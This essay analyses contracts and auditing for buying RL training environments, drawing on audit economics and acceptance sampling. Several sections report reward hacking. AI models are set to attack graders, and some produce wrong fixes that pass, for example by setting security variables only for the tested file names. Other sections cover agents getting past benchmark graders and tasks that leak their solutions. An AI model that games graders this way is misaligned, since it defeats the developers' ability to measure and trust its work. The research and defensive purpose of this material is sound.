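Brazilian mayors did not know their odds of being audited, because the number of lotteries depended on the federal budget and varied between one and seven a year. Avis and colleagues therefore think that mayors judged the risk from their own experience and that of others. Consistent with this, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with local media. A supplier may learn in the same way. If it takes shortcuts on five tasks in a batch, it has a 93% chance of hearing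 nothing, and may conclude that nobody is checking. The buyer can correct that impression by sending the supplier a list of the 40 inspected tasks after every delivery, even when all of them passed.

Avis and colleagues summarise another experiment, which tested the effect of announcing the odds of an audit. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. This raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

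The Brazilian audits did less to reduce incompetence. Avis and colleagues found no reduction in mismanagement, such as incorrectly completed documents and badly stored medical equipment. This supports the distinction between opportunist and careless suppliers, since the threat of punishment changes people's choices more readily than their abilities. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that the same audits changed little among municipal bureaucrats in the short run. The only improvement was in managerial practices, and it lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. So a penalty that worries a supplier's chief executive may have little effect on the habits of the people who write the tasks.

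### Records that somebody else keeps

Tax authorities have an advantage over the road auditors because they get much of their information from someone other than the taxpayer. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

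According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authority. On income that only the taxpayer reported, it was 37%. About 95% of all income was of the first kind, so overall evasion was only around 2%. The low total evidently owes a lot to the reporting system and not just to Danish honesty. (Part of the gap may come from differences between people, since the self-employed report more of their own income than employees do. The figures also leave out any evasion that the auditors failed to find.)

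Kleven and colleagues found that people declared more self-reported income after receiving a letter threatening an audit, and that the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit. An audit in the previous year also had a substantial effect, which suggests that Danish taxpayers, like Brazilian mayors, revise their estimate of the risk after being audited.

This experiment is probably the most useful one for someone drafting a contract. Suppose the supplier states that a second expert solved every task without seeing the answer, and that someone spent an afternoon trying to cheat each grader. The buyer has only the supplier's word for this, as a tax agency does with self-reported income. The buyer could instead host the environments on its own servers and require the supplier to do both jobs there, so that every attempt leaves a dated rollout. A program could then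 list within minutes which of the 2,000 tasks nobody had tried to solve or attack. That check would cover the whole batch, so the inspectors could spend their 40 audits on faults that don't show up in the logs.

Such logs are weaker evidence than a Danish wage report. An employer and an employee have to agree on the same lie to falsify a wage, but a contractor can falsify a log by leaving a session open or letting a language model do the solving, and the contractor works for the supplier that benefits. The logs would still make it hard to hide the crudest shortcut, which is skipping the work altogether.

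### Auditors who depend on the firm they audit

A supplier may offer to check its own tasks, or to hire an outside firm to certify them. The Indian state of Gujarat has required the second kind of check since 1996. Its most polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a licensed auditor, whom they choose and pay. The rules looked strict: no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, each team had to renew its licence every two years, and an auditor could lose that licence for a false report.

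*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' reports with measurements that independent engineers took at the same plants. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit on particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so at least some auditors were probably inventing their numbers.

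For two years, the researchers and the regulator tried a different system on a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

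False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly about the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors signing up. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where only 14% of the engineers' measurements fell.

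The plants also polluted less, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This was because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, and in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where dirty readings were likely to be punished, much as Stigler's argument for graded penalties would suggest. Accurate audits of RL tasks would have as little effect on minor defects if the buyer never penalized suppliers for those defects.

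Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, and there is tentative evidence that the repeat visits had an effect of their own. The researchers doubt that any one part would have achieved much alone. An auditor still chosen by the plant would gain from a reputation for leniency, and one whose work nobody repeated could keep the higher fee and go on making up readings. The experiment ran for only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

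A certificate from a firm that the supplier picks and pays is worth very little to the developer, even if that firm could lose its licence. The developer can sometimes tell from the price that the firm will not inspect every task. If a real inspection costs $1,000, as assumed earlier, a fee of $100,000 to certify 2,000 tasks covers only 100 inspections. A supplier's in-house checks are still worth having because they help an honest supplier find its own mistakes, but they are not a reason for the developer to inspect fewer tasks.

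A buyer that wants an outside auditor could copy the arrangement used in Gujarat. Both parties pay into a joint account, a public draw picks the auditor from an agreed list, and a second expert repeats a fifth of the inspections, or eight of the 40. Suppose a tenth of the tasks contain shortcuts, a careful inspector catches 70% of them, and the auditor passes everything without looking. The eight repeat inspections then have a 44% chance of exposing at least one missed shortcut in a single batch, and a 90% chance over four batches. If the auditor is careful and the two inspectors miss shortcuts independently, the repeat inspections would still expose a missed shortcut in about 16% of batches. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss an auditor over a single disagreement, and a record over several batches is much more informative.

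The buyer's own inspectors face the opposite temptation, because every defect they report saves their employer money. Accuracy-based pay should therefore count as errors both the sound tasks an auditor rejected and the bad tasks the auditor passed. Repeat inspections need to cover rejected tasks as well as passed ones.

The Indonesian experiment included a cheaper test of independence, in which people in some villages received anonymous forms for commenting on the road project. Missing spending fell by five to nine percentage points, depending on the calculation, when schools handed out the forms. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads linked to the village government handed them out, and the comments were kinder, apparently because the heads had given the forms to their friends. A developer that wants to hear from a supplier's contractors should not let the supplier choose which ones.

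Official audits can also discourage other people from keeping watch. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, revisited Olken's experiment and found that involving villagers greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit but had no effect where there was one. Researchers at an AI developer who train on the tasks are often the first to see a strange rollout, and they may stop reporting such things if they assume that the audit team will catch them.

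### More inspections or larger penalties

Research on crime suggests that a 10% audit rate with a penalty of about $5,700 per caught shortcut would work better than a 2% rate with a penalty of $28,600, although in theory the two deter equally well. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for a deterrent effect is far more consistent for certainty than for severity, and that the certainty of getting caught is what matters. Lengthening already long prison sentences seems to deter very little.

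This may not apply directly to suppliers. The extra years of a long prison sentence are far in the future, and many offenders act on impulse or don't know what sentence they risk. A contractual penalty, by contrast, is money due soon after the finding, and the supplier's finance department can include it in its calculations.

In a comparison closer to a firm's position, Avis and colleagues used their results from Brazil to simulate other policies. Raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% would reduce it by about 9.8%. Raising the probability of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who cannot run again, and by 14.6% among first-term mayors. For second-term mayors, then, probability and severity are almost interchangeable, as in Becker's model. This is limited support for the model, because the simulation already assumes that mayors weigh both the chance and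 the severity of punishment.

The larger figure for first-term mayors makes sense because an audit also informs voters. A supplier that hopes for another contract is in a similar position, because a finding reduces the buyer's trust as well as triggering the penalty. More frequent inspections, unlike larger penalties, put that trust at risk more often.

Neither the probability of an audit nor the severity of the punishment has much effect when the other is very low. In Java, almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain but there was little prospect of punishment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospitals in Buenos Aires in which higher wages, which gave employees more to lose, reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

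A supplier also learns its odds of being caught faster when there are more inspections. Suppose it takes shortcuts on 20 of the 2,000 tasks in each batch. With 40 inspections, it gets caught at least once in about a quarter of its batches, and with 200, in about three quarters. The extra 160 inspections would cost $160,000, or 8% of the price of the batch, which is a lot to pay every time. A reasonable compromise is to inspect 200 tasks in a new supplier's first delivery and 40 in later ones, and to set the penalty from the start at the $28,600 that the lower rate requires. Olken's auditors did something similar when they visited one village in each subdistrict early on, mainly to show that the audits were real.

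### When a fine becomes a price

In all these experiments, a higher expected penalty reduced misbehaviour. The best-known counterexample is *A Fine Is a Price*, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, less than $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine.

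One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the delay into a service they could buy. Another is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late. For all they knew, the centre might have refused to keep the child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was ten shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed.

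Ten centres in one city are weak evidence about human behaviour in general, and the fine was tiny. Guilt also matters less between two companies that already negotiate over money, although the individuals who write and check tasks may well feel it. The second explanation applies more readily to suppliers. A start-up with a single large customer may assume that it would lose the account if the customer caught it cheating. If the contract then promises a refund for each faulty task and mentions no other consequence, the start-up learns that a $400 saving from cheating has an expected cost of $14.

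The $243,000 penalty covers the buyer's whole loss, so the buyer would have little reason to care whether the supplier saw it as a punishment or a fee. The $28,600 penalty only cancels the supplier's saving, so the buyer still needs the supplier to believe that deliberate shortcuts are forbidden, not just expensive. The contract can make this explicit by treating a deliberate shortcut as a breach that lets the buyer end the agreement even after the supplier has paid the penalty.

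## What the contract must define as a defect

A ban on deliberate shortcuts is useful only if the buyer can prove that the supplier took one. Economists distinguish facts that both parties can observe from facts that they can also prove to a court or an arbitrator. Buyer and supplier may both know that a grader is sloppy, but if the contract penalises "poor quality", an arbitrator has only their opinions as evidence. The contract should therefore define each defect by a test that gives the same result whichever side runs it on the delivered files.

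### Tests for five kinds of fault

The most damaging defect is a grader that passes an empty or wrong answer. The quickest test is to run the grader on the untouched environment, where it should report a failure. A harder test is to remove part of the supplier's own reference solution and run the grader again. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building graders automatically, ran this harder test on DeepSWE, a collection of programming tasks. In 36 of 106 tasks, the grader gave full marks to a fix with a piece missing.

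The buyer can also have a capable model attack the grader. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write wrong fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. When a fix passed, Rajan ran it and the real fix on the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently from the real one, and this rose to 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. One such fix set security variables only for the exact file names that appeared in the test.

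Under a contract that forbids "hackable" graders without naming the attacker, a task could therefore become defective whenever a stronger model comes out. A fairer rule would allow attacks by any model on public sale on the delivery date, since the supplier could have used it too, and would fix the number of attempts. How the contract defines the fault matters just as much. On average, only 21.8% of the tasks accepted a fix from Sonnet 5.5 that failed on a case described in the bug report. In the rest of the 57.8%, the difference appeared only on other inputs, where the supplier could reasonably say that the instruction left the choice open.

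Graders that are language models can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Veritas* found that in MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks with one shared model as judge, the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input. The contract can require a grader to give the same verdict each time it grades the same answer, over several repeats. That seems achievable, because *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports no variation in 225 replays of reference solutions across 72 environments, although reference solutions are probably the easiest answers to judge.

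An unsolvable task is harder to define. The grader must at least pass the reference solution, but it may still require something that only the reference solution contains. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the instruction, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. A better check is to give an expert only the instruction. The task is defective if the grader rejects an answer that follows the instruction. If the expert can't produce such an answer, the task may be hard rather than defective.

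Leaked solutions are easier to check for. A script can list every change in the project's history made after the task's starting point and search the files for parts of the reference solution. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the RL environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the project history. Models can also find answers online. NIST, the American standards institute, describes tests in which models scored about 15% lower after the evaluator blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public test sets.

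The contract should count the openings that a set of tasks permits as defects, though a supplier may object that no model ever used them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes these from the openings that models actually used. Both sides can find permitted openings in the files. Actual use depends on which model the buyer trains, and the evidence of it is in rollouts that only the buyer holds.

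The contract's definition of a duplicate needs a similarity threshold and a list of collections to compare against. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for RL environments, has integrated about 365,000 open tasks that could form part of that list. Public material is risky because a model may have been trained on the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the real fix or the exact wording of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. But a ban on all public material would exclude much legitimate work, since many repository tasks start from public code. A practical rule is to require the supplier to declare the source of every task and to count an undeclared public source as a defect.

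The last candidate is a pass rate outside an agreed band. The lower limit might be 2 or 3%, and the upper limit 70%, the level at which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought a developer might discard a task. The contract has to specify the model, its settings and the number of attempts, and allow for chance. A task with a true pass rate of 3% has about a 14% chance of producing no success in 64 attempts, and a 2% chance in 128. At Mechanize's estimate of $7.50 per attempt, 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 tasks in the invented contract would cost $960,000, so the buyer will probably use results from its first round of training. It should give the supplier the rollouts for any task it rejects. Difficulty is hard to predict, and a pass rate outside the band is weak evidence of a shortcut, so replacing the task is a fairer remedy than a penalty.

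Buyers will still find faults that their definitions missed. The contract can let them widen the definitions, provided the new ones apply only to later orders.

### How many faults honest work contains

Even careful reviewers miss many faulty tasks. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks, then selected 500. In 2026, it had at least six software engineers re-examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected solutions that lacked implementation details the instruction did not require, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it did not mention.

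These tasks were not typical of the set, since impossible tasks are overrepresented among those a model fails. But even if the other 362 had no defects, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Rajan reports that the maintainers repaired or retired 480 of the 731, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. When Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 still accepted a wrong fix.

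Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, received an average of three hours of human review per task, according to *every benchmark is broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its makers also had an AI agent try to cheat on every task. The next version nevertheless fixed problems in about 30% of the tasks. At three hours per task, reviewing the tasks in the invented contract would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

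Larger audits rely mostly on AI reviewers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, set to attack 1,860 command-line tasks, found ways to pass 22% of them without doing the work. Researchers checked the first 49 flagged tasks by hand and found no false alarms. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reports major problems in 25.7%. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 41.5% in medicine, so a single tolerated defect rate will not suit every subject.

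Collections made for training can be worse. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer judged only 35.8%, 10.1% and 3.3% of the environments in three candidate training pools to be clean. The most common complaint was that the grader was too weak. The researchers warn that the reviewer sometimes flagged clean environments and sometimes missed flawed ones. It also complained about tasks whose only fault was being too easy, which a contract might not treat as a defect.

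None of these figures measures the defect rate of commercial suppliers, whose tasks are mostly secret. The figures also depend heavily on the test. In DeepSWE, removing a piece of the reference solution exposed defects in 34% of the graders examined, while Rajan's single round of attacks exposed defects in 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Some collections do well. Rajan's attackers got past the graders in only 2 of 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Still, a buyer can't reasonably expect 2,000 tasks without a defect.

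Suppose that an honest supplier delivers tasks with a 22% defect rate. That is 440 defective tasks, and if the contract charges $28,600 for each one caught, they cost the supplier an average of $176,000, more than a quarter of its $660,000 gross margin. A supplier with a defect rate of only 2% would still have a 43% chance of at least one finding in the 40 inspections. The contract therefore needs a tolerated level, which the two sides could set after measuring a small pilot batch with the agreed tests. (How many findings in a sample are compatible with that level is a statistical question.)

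The contract must also specify how to count a fault that many tasks share. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used an AI agent to attack ten well-known benchmarks and got past the grader on almost every task in nine of them. The cause was usually a flaw in the overall design rather than hundreds of separate mistakes. If all 2,000 tasks used one faulty grading program, inspectors would report between 28 and 40 defects, and the supplier could owe more than $1.1 million for a single bug. The contract could charge one penalty for a shared fault and require the supplier to repair every affected task. The single penalty should apply only if the supplier carried out the agreed tests, so that suppliers can't save money by never testing the shared program.

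### Liability for any defect or only for careless ones

Under strict liability, the supplier pays for every defect, whatever the cause. The buyer only has to prove that the defect was in the files at delivery, using a digital fingerprint of them and a repeatable test. The supplier also has reason to invent better checks, because even excusable defects cost it money. But it will want a higher price for carrying that risk. At the $243,000 penalty, which covers the buyer's whole loss, 440 defects would cost the supplier about $1.5 million on average, or roughly $750 for every task in the batch.

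If the supplier is liable only for carelessness, a firm that takes the agreed precautions pays no penalty, and the buyer bears the cost of the faults that remain. The buyer must also prove what the supplier failed to do. A phrase such as "reasonable care" would be hard to apply in such a young trade, so the contract should list the required steps, for example an empty-answer test, a blind solve and a set number of attacks on each grader. The buyer can use dated logs on its server to check whether the supplier took them. But the supplier then has little reason to do anything that isn't on the list.

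Intent is the hardest to prove. The buyer would need internal messages, a witness or a pattern that could not be accidental, such as the same log copied into hundreds of tasks.

Combining these rules works better than using any one alone. The supplier refunds or replaces every defective task that inspectors find and pays the $28,600 penalty for each one that also lacks a genuine record of an agreed step. The lab can terminate the contract if it proves the defects were intentional. At a 22% defect rate, an honest supplier would then refund about six tasks per batch, or $6,000, instead of paying $176,000 in penalties. An opportunist that skips the steps would have to fake the logs to avoid the penalty, and inspectors can look for fakes in the 40 tasks they open.

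### When honest people disagree about a grader

A manual check for *ProbeAgent* covered 20 randomly chosen environments. One had a wrong expected answer, which is a defect rate of 5%. If ambiguity about the output format also counts as a defect, the total rises to six, or 30%. Some graders, for instance, rejected an answer for its spacing when the instruction didn't specify any. The supplier may think any competent programmer would guess the right format, while the buyer may think the task teaches guessing.

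OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro disagreed too. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the software engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say that the main fault was tests that let incomplete work pass. Rajan found similar uncertainty in 873 successful rollouts from a public training set. Two AI reviewers, working separately, agreed that 6.4% were wrong fixes, and at least one of them judged 10.5% to be wrong. A disagreement of that size would affect about 80 of the 2,000 tasks, but only one or two of the 40 that inspectors open.

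With so few disputes, the parties can afford to send them to expert determination, in which an independent specialist decides a narrow technical question and both parties agree in advance to accept the decision. It is usually faster than arbitration, which resembles a private trial. The buyer submits an answer, the grader's verdict on it and the sentence in the instruction that makes the verdict wrong. The supplier replies within a fixed time. The expert then runs the files and decides whether a competent reader of the instruction would have accepted the answer.

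If the instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, the contract should count that as a defect, because the supplier wrote both the instruction and the grader. Making the loser pay the expert's fee discourages weak claims from either side. The expert should rely on running code wherever possible. In Rajan's study, an AI judge assessed whether new tests blocked known wrong fixes, and it was wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that Rajan could check by running those tests after an initial screening.

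### Breaches that leave no trace in the files

Some promises, such as a promise not to subcontract without telling the buyer, concern the supplier's conduct, and inspecting the tasks will not show whether it kept them. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a data order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the work was careful and the rest was padding. A random sample of the whole delivery would probably expose the padding, but checking only the first few items would not. If a subcontractor does acceptable work, however, the buyer may never learn that strangers have seen its training plans. To find out, the buyer needs the right to inspect the supplier's contracts and payment records.

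The tests above also can't detect weak security, because sound tasks pass them whether or not the supplier's servers are secure. Hackers broke into Mercor in 2026, and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that the breach exposed four terabytes of data, led to a class action and caused Meta to pause its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the breach might affect competition between countries, because such firms' datasets are a large part of why models keep improving. The contract can require outside security tests and prompt notice of any breach, with penalties for missing either.

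Reselling exclusive work is tempting because a second copy costs almost nothing to make. If the $1,000 price in the invented contract bought exclusivity, the usual non-exclusive price would be about $200 to $250, and one secret resale of the batch would bring in $400,000 to $500,000. To detect resale, the buyer could plant canary strings, unique sequences of characters that reveal copying if they turn up elsewhere. It could also test whether a competitor's model knows the tasks, as OpenAI did when it tested other companies' models for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified. A model that had only practised on a task might not be able to repeat its text, so failing this test would be weak evidence that the task had not been resold.

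Customers may also know little about a supplier's legitimate business. EconoTimes summarises a November 2026 investigation by ChinaTalk that named nine American data companies in connection with work for Chinese AI developers. ChinaTalk said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. It also said the evidence varied between companies, and the list does not establish that all nine sold RL environments. Suppliers can sell standard products to several customers, and these accounts do not show that any company broke an exclusivity agreement.

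The sales are controversial for other reasons. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that American policymakers could use existing law to stop them. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) reports that Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor, refuses such business, and that two House committees recommended in November that Congress examine it. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that Mercor's chief executive has rejected accusations from rivals that the company helps Chinese customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A developer that objects to such sales needs a clause that forbids them or requires disclosure, since an exclusivity clause covers only the tasks the developer bought. Suppliers may resist disclosure because their other customers want secrecy too.

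### What is known of real contracts

Very little contract wording is public. Barber and Denain report prices, contract sizes and the premium for exclusivity, but no clauses on acceptance, rework or refunds. Huxiu describes quality standards in the Chinese trade as vague, and says that buyers who find messy data blacklist the supplier.

Bounty programmes are more open. Prime Intellect pays outside developers to build particular environments. Beginners can attempt some of them freely and must apply for others. In an earlier version of the programme, developers could reserve a job by submitting a draft or a design document. A buyer that reviews the finished work before paying can demand corrections first, so it needs a refund clause less. Such a review is harder when 2,000 tasks arrive at once, because the buyer's experts will open only 40 of them.

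## Rejecting or repricing a whole delivery on the strength of a sample

A buyer who has inspected 40 tasks from a delivery of 2,000 must decide whether to pay in full, send the whole batch back, or pay less for it. Factories have faced this choice with mass-produced parts for about a century. They use acceptance sampling, which means judging a batch by a random sample from it. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed much of this method at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1920s on. The American armed forces adopted a related system as MIL-STD-105 in 1950, and the international standard ISO 2859-1 grew out of it.

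ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the second edition of ISO 2859-1, is meant both to keep out bad goods and to make suppliers maintain their average quality through "the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" (a lot is a batch). It covers data and records as well as manufactured parts.

### Sample size and acceptance number

A simple sampling plan consists of two numbers. The sample size is how many items the inspectors open, and the acceptance number is the most defects they can find without the buyer rejecting the batch.

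Suppose the acceptance number in the invented contract is zero, so a single finding sends back all 2,000 tasks. An honest supplier with defects in 1% of its tasks has a 0.7% chance of a finding at each inspection, so the buyer rejects its batch 24.5% of the time. If the acceptance number is one, the buyer also accepts the batch when inspectors find exactly one defect. The chance of that is 40 × 0.007 × 0.993^39, or 21.3%, so the rejection rate falls to 3.2%. A supplier with shortcuts in 10% of its tasks gains less from the change, as its rejection rate falls from 94.5% to 78%.

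A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the share of defective items. The table instead gives the chance of rejection for three plans.

| Defective tasks | 40 opened, 1 finding rejects | 40 opened, 2 findings reject | 80 opened, 3 findings reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 43.1% | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 41.1% | 53.4% |
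| 10% | 94.5% | 78.0% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.9% |

The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. If the two sides regard a 1% defect rate as good and 10% as bad, the middle plan has a producer's risk of 3.2% and a consumer's risk of 22%. Changing the acceptance number lowers one risk but raises the other. Only a larger sample lowers both, and the 40 extra inspections in the last column cost $40,000.

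If a rejected batch earns the supplier nothing, the acceptance number greatly affects how much an honest firm can expect to lose. With 1% defects, the firm loses an average of $490,000 of its $660,000 gross margin if one finding rejects the batch, but $64,000 if rejection takes two. Both plans deter a supplier from filling a whole batch with shortcuts, because they would almost always reject it, and the supplier would lose the $2 million price to save $800,000.

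Forty inspections are enough only if the agreed defect rate is low. An honest supplier with the 22% defect rate considered earlier would fail the two-finding plan 99% of the time. If the buyer raised the acceptance number to ten, that supplier's batches would pass 96% of the time. But if the supplier then added shortcuts to another 10% of the batch, the buyer would reject it only 27% of the time. A buyer in this position needs a much larger sample or a supplier that makes fewer mistakes.

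Second opinions are essential here too, because inspectors can wrongly fail sound tasks. If they fail 5% of the sound tasks they inspect, the two-finding plan rejects a batch with no defects 60% of the time.

The contract also has to cover what happens after a rejection. Many of Dodge and Romig's plans required inspecting every item in a rejected batch and replacing the bad ones. For RL tasks at $1,000 per inspection, that would cost as much as the batch itself. It would be cheaper for the supplier to rerun the agreed automatic tests on every task, repair what fails and resubmit. But the supplier could also resubmit the batch unchanged. If 10% of the tasks have shortcuts, the batch would have a 22% chance of passing each time and a better than even chance of passing within three attempts. The buyer can compare digital fingerprints to see which files have changed, and should take a larger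 sample the second time.

### Cheaper inspection for a good record

Forty inspections give little evidence about one batch, but results accumulate across batches, and ISO 2859-1 uses them to set how strictly the buyer inspects the next one. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the rules as a chart. Inspection starts at a normal level. If the buyer rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, it moves to tightened inspection, which usually means a lower acceptance number. It returns to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. Good results also add to a score, and at 30 points the buyer moves to reduced inspection, which uses a smaller sample. A single rejection ends reduced inspection. If the buyer rejects five batches during tightened inspection, it stops inspecting, and so stops accepting deliveries, until the supplier has improved.

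The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds another reward, skip-lot sampling. If both the supplier and its product qualify, the buyer can accept some batches without inspection, choosing at random which ones to skip.

These rules suit a factory that ships every week better than they suit an AI developer. Under the usual scoring, a batch accepted on a plan that tolerates one finding adds two points, and a rejection resets the score to zero. A supplier would need 15 accepted batches in a row to earn reduced inspection, which takes nearly four years at one order a quarter. A supplier could also deliver seven bad batches, worth $14 million at the invented price, before being suspended. A developer would want to reduce inspection and suspend suppliers sooner. If it granted reduced inspection after five accepted batches, a supplier with 1% defects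 would have an 85% chance of earning it with its first five. A supplier with shortcuts in 5% of its tasks would have a 7% chance, and one with shortcuts in 10% would have almost none.

Reduced inspection is an incentive only if the supplier benefits from it. Cutting the sample from 40 to 16 would save the buyer $24,000 per batch, and the contract could pass some of that on to the supplier as a higher price or quicker acceptance. The smaller sample also makes moderate cheating safer. If 10% of the batch has shortcuts, the chance of at least one finding falls from 94.5% to 69%. Wholesale cheating would still almost certainly be caught, since even ten inspections would miss it only about six times in a million.

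Skipping batches is riskier, because a supplier can take shortcuts undetected in any batch that nobody inspects. If rejection costs the supplier the whole $2 million, taking shortcuts throughout becomes unprofitable once the buyer inspects more than 40% of batches. Leaving aside future business, inspecting half the batches would therefore be enough, but inspecting a third would not. The supplier must not learn which batches the buyer will skip until after delivery.

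An honest firm can get stuck on tightened inspection. If one finding rejects the batch, a supplier with 1% defects has only a 25% chance of passing the next five batches in a row. ISO intends the rules for a series of batches from one supplier using one production process, and recommends applying them separately to each if there are several. For RL tasks, that could mean keeping separate records for a supplier's coding team and its spreadsheet team, so that one team's mistakes don't put the other on tightened inspection.

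### Terms that careless suppliers turn down

The sampling plan also affects which firms will sign. In *Supply Chain Contracts and Food Safety*, Starbird (2005) considers a hypothetical buyer of food ingredients that pays $1.03 for each lot that passes a contamination test. The test is right 99% of the time for both clean and contaminated lots. Clean production costs $1.00 per lot, but a supplier that lets 10% of its lots become contaminated can produce for $0.74 per lot. The supplier pays $0.50 to dispose of each lot that fails. If a contaminated lot passes and causes $100 of harm, the supplier bears half.

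Under these terms, a supplier with no contamination earns 0.46 cents per lot. At 4% contamination it earns 0.20 cents, and at 6% it loses 0.24 cents, even though its production costs are lower. Suppliers with contamination above about 5% would therefore refuse the contract, without the buyer having to identify them.

The same calculation works for RL tasks. With a gross margin of 33%, a supplier whose rejected batches earn nothing breaks even when the chance of rejection is 33%. The break-even defect rate is about 4.2% under the plan that rejects on two findings and about 1.4% under the plan that rejects on one. Starbird warns that no supplier will sign if failure costs too much, and every supplier will sign if it costs too little. Given the defect rates found in public task collections, a limit of 1.4% might leave a developer with no bidders. The method also relies on suppliers knowing their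 own defect rates. A start-up that has never measured its rate may sign a contract that will ruin it, which is another reason to begin with a pilot batch.

In Starbird's example, a supplier with 2% contamination earns 0.43 cents per lot, almost as much as one with none, so a supplier already comfortably below the limit has little reason to improve. If the buyer can't distinguish the best suppliers from those just below the limit, it will offer a price that the best ones find too low, and they may become less careful.

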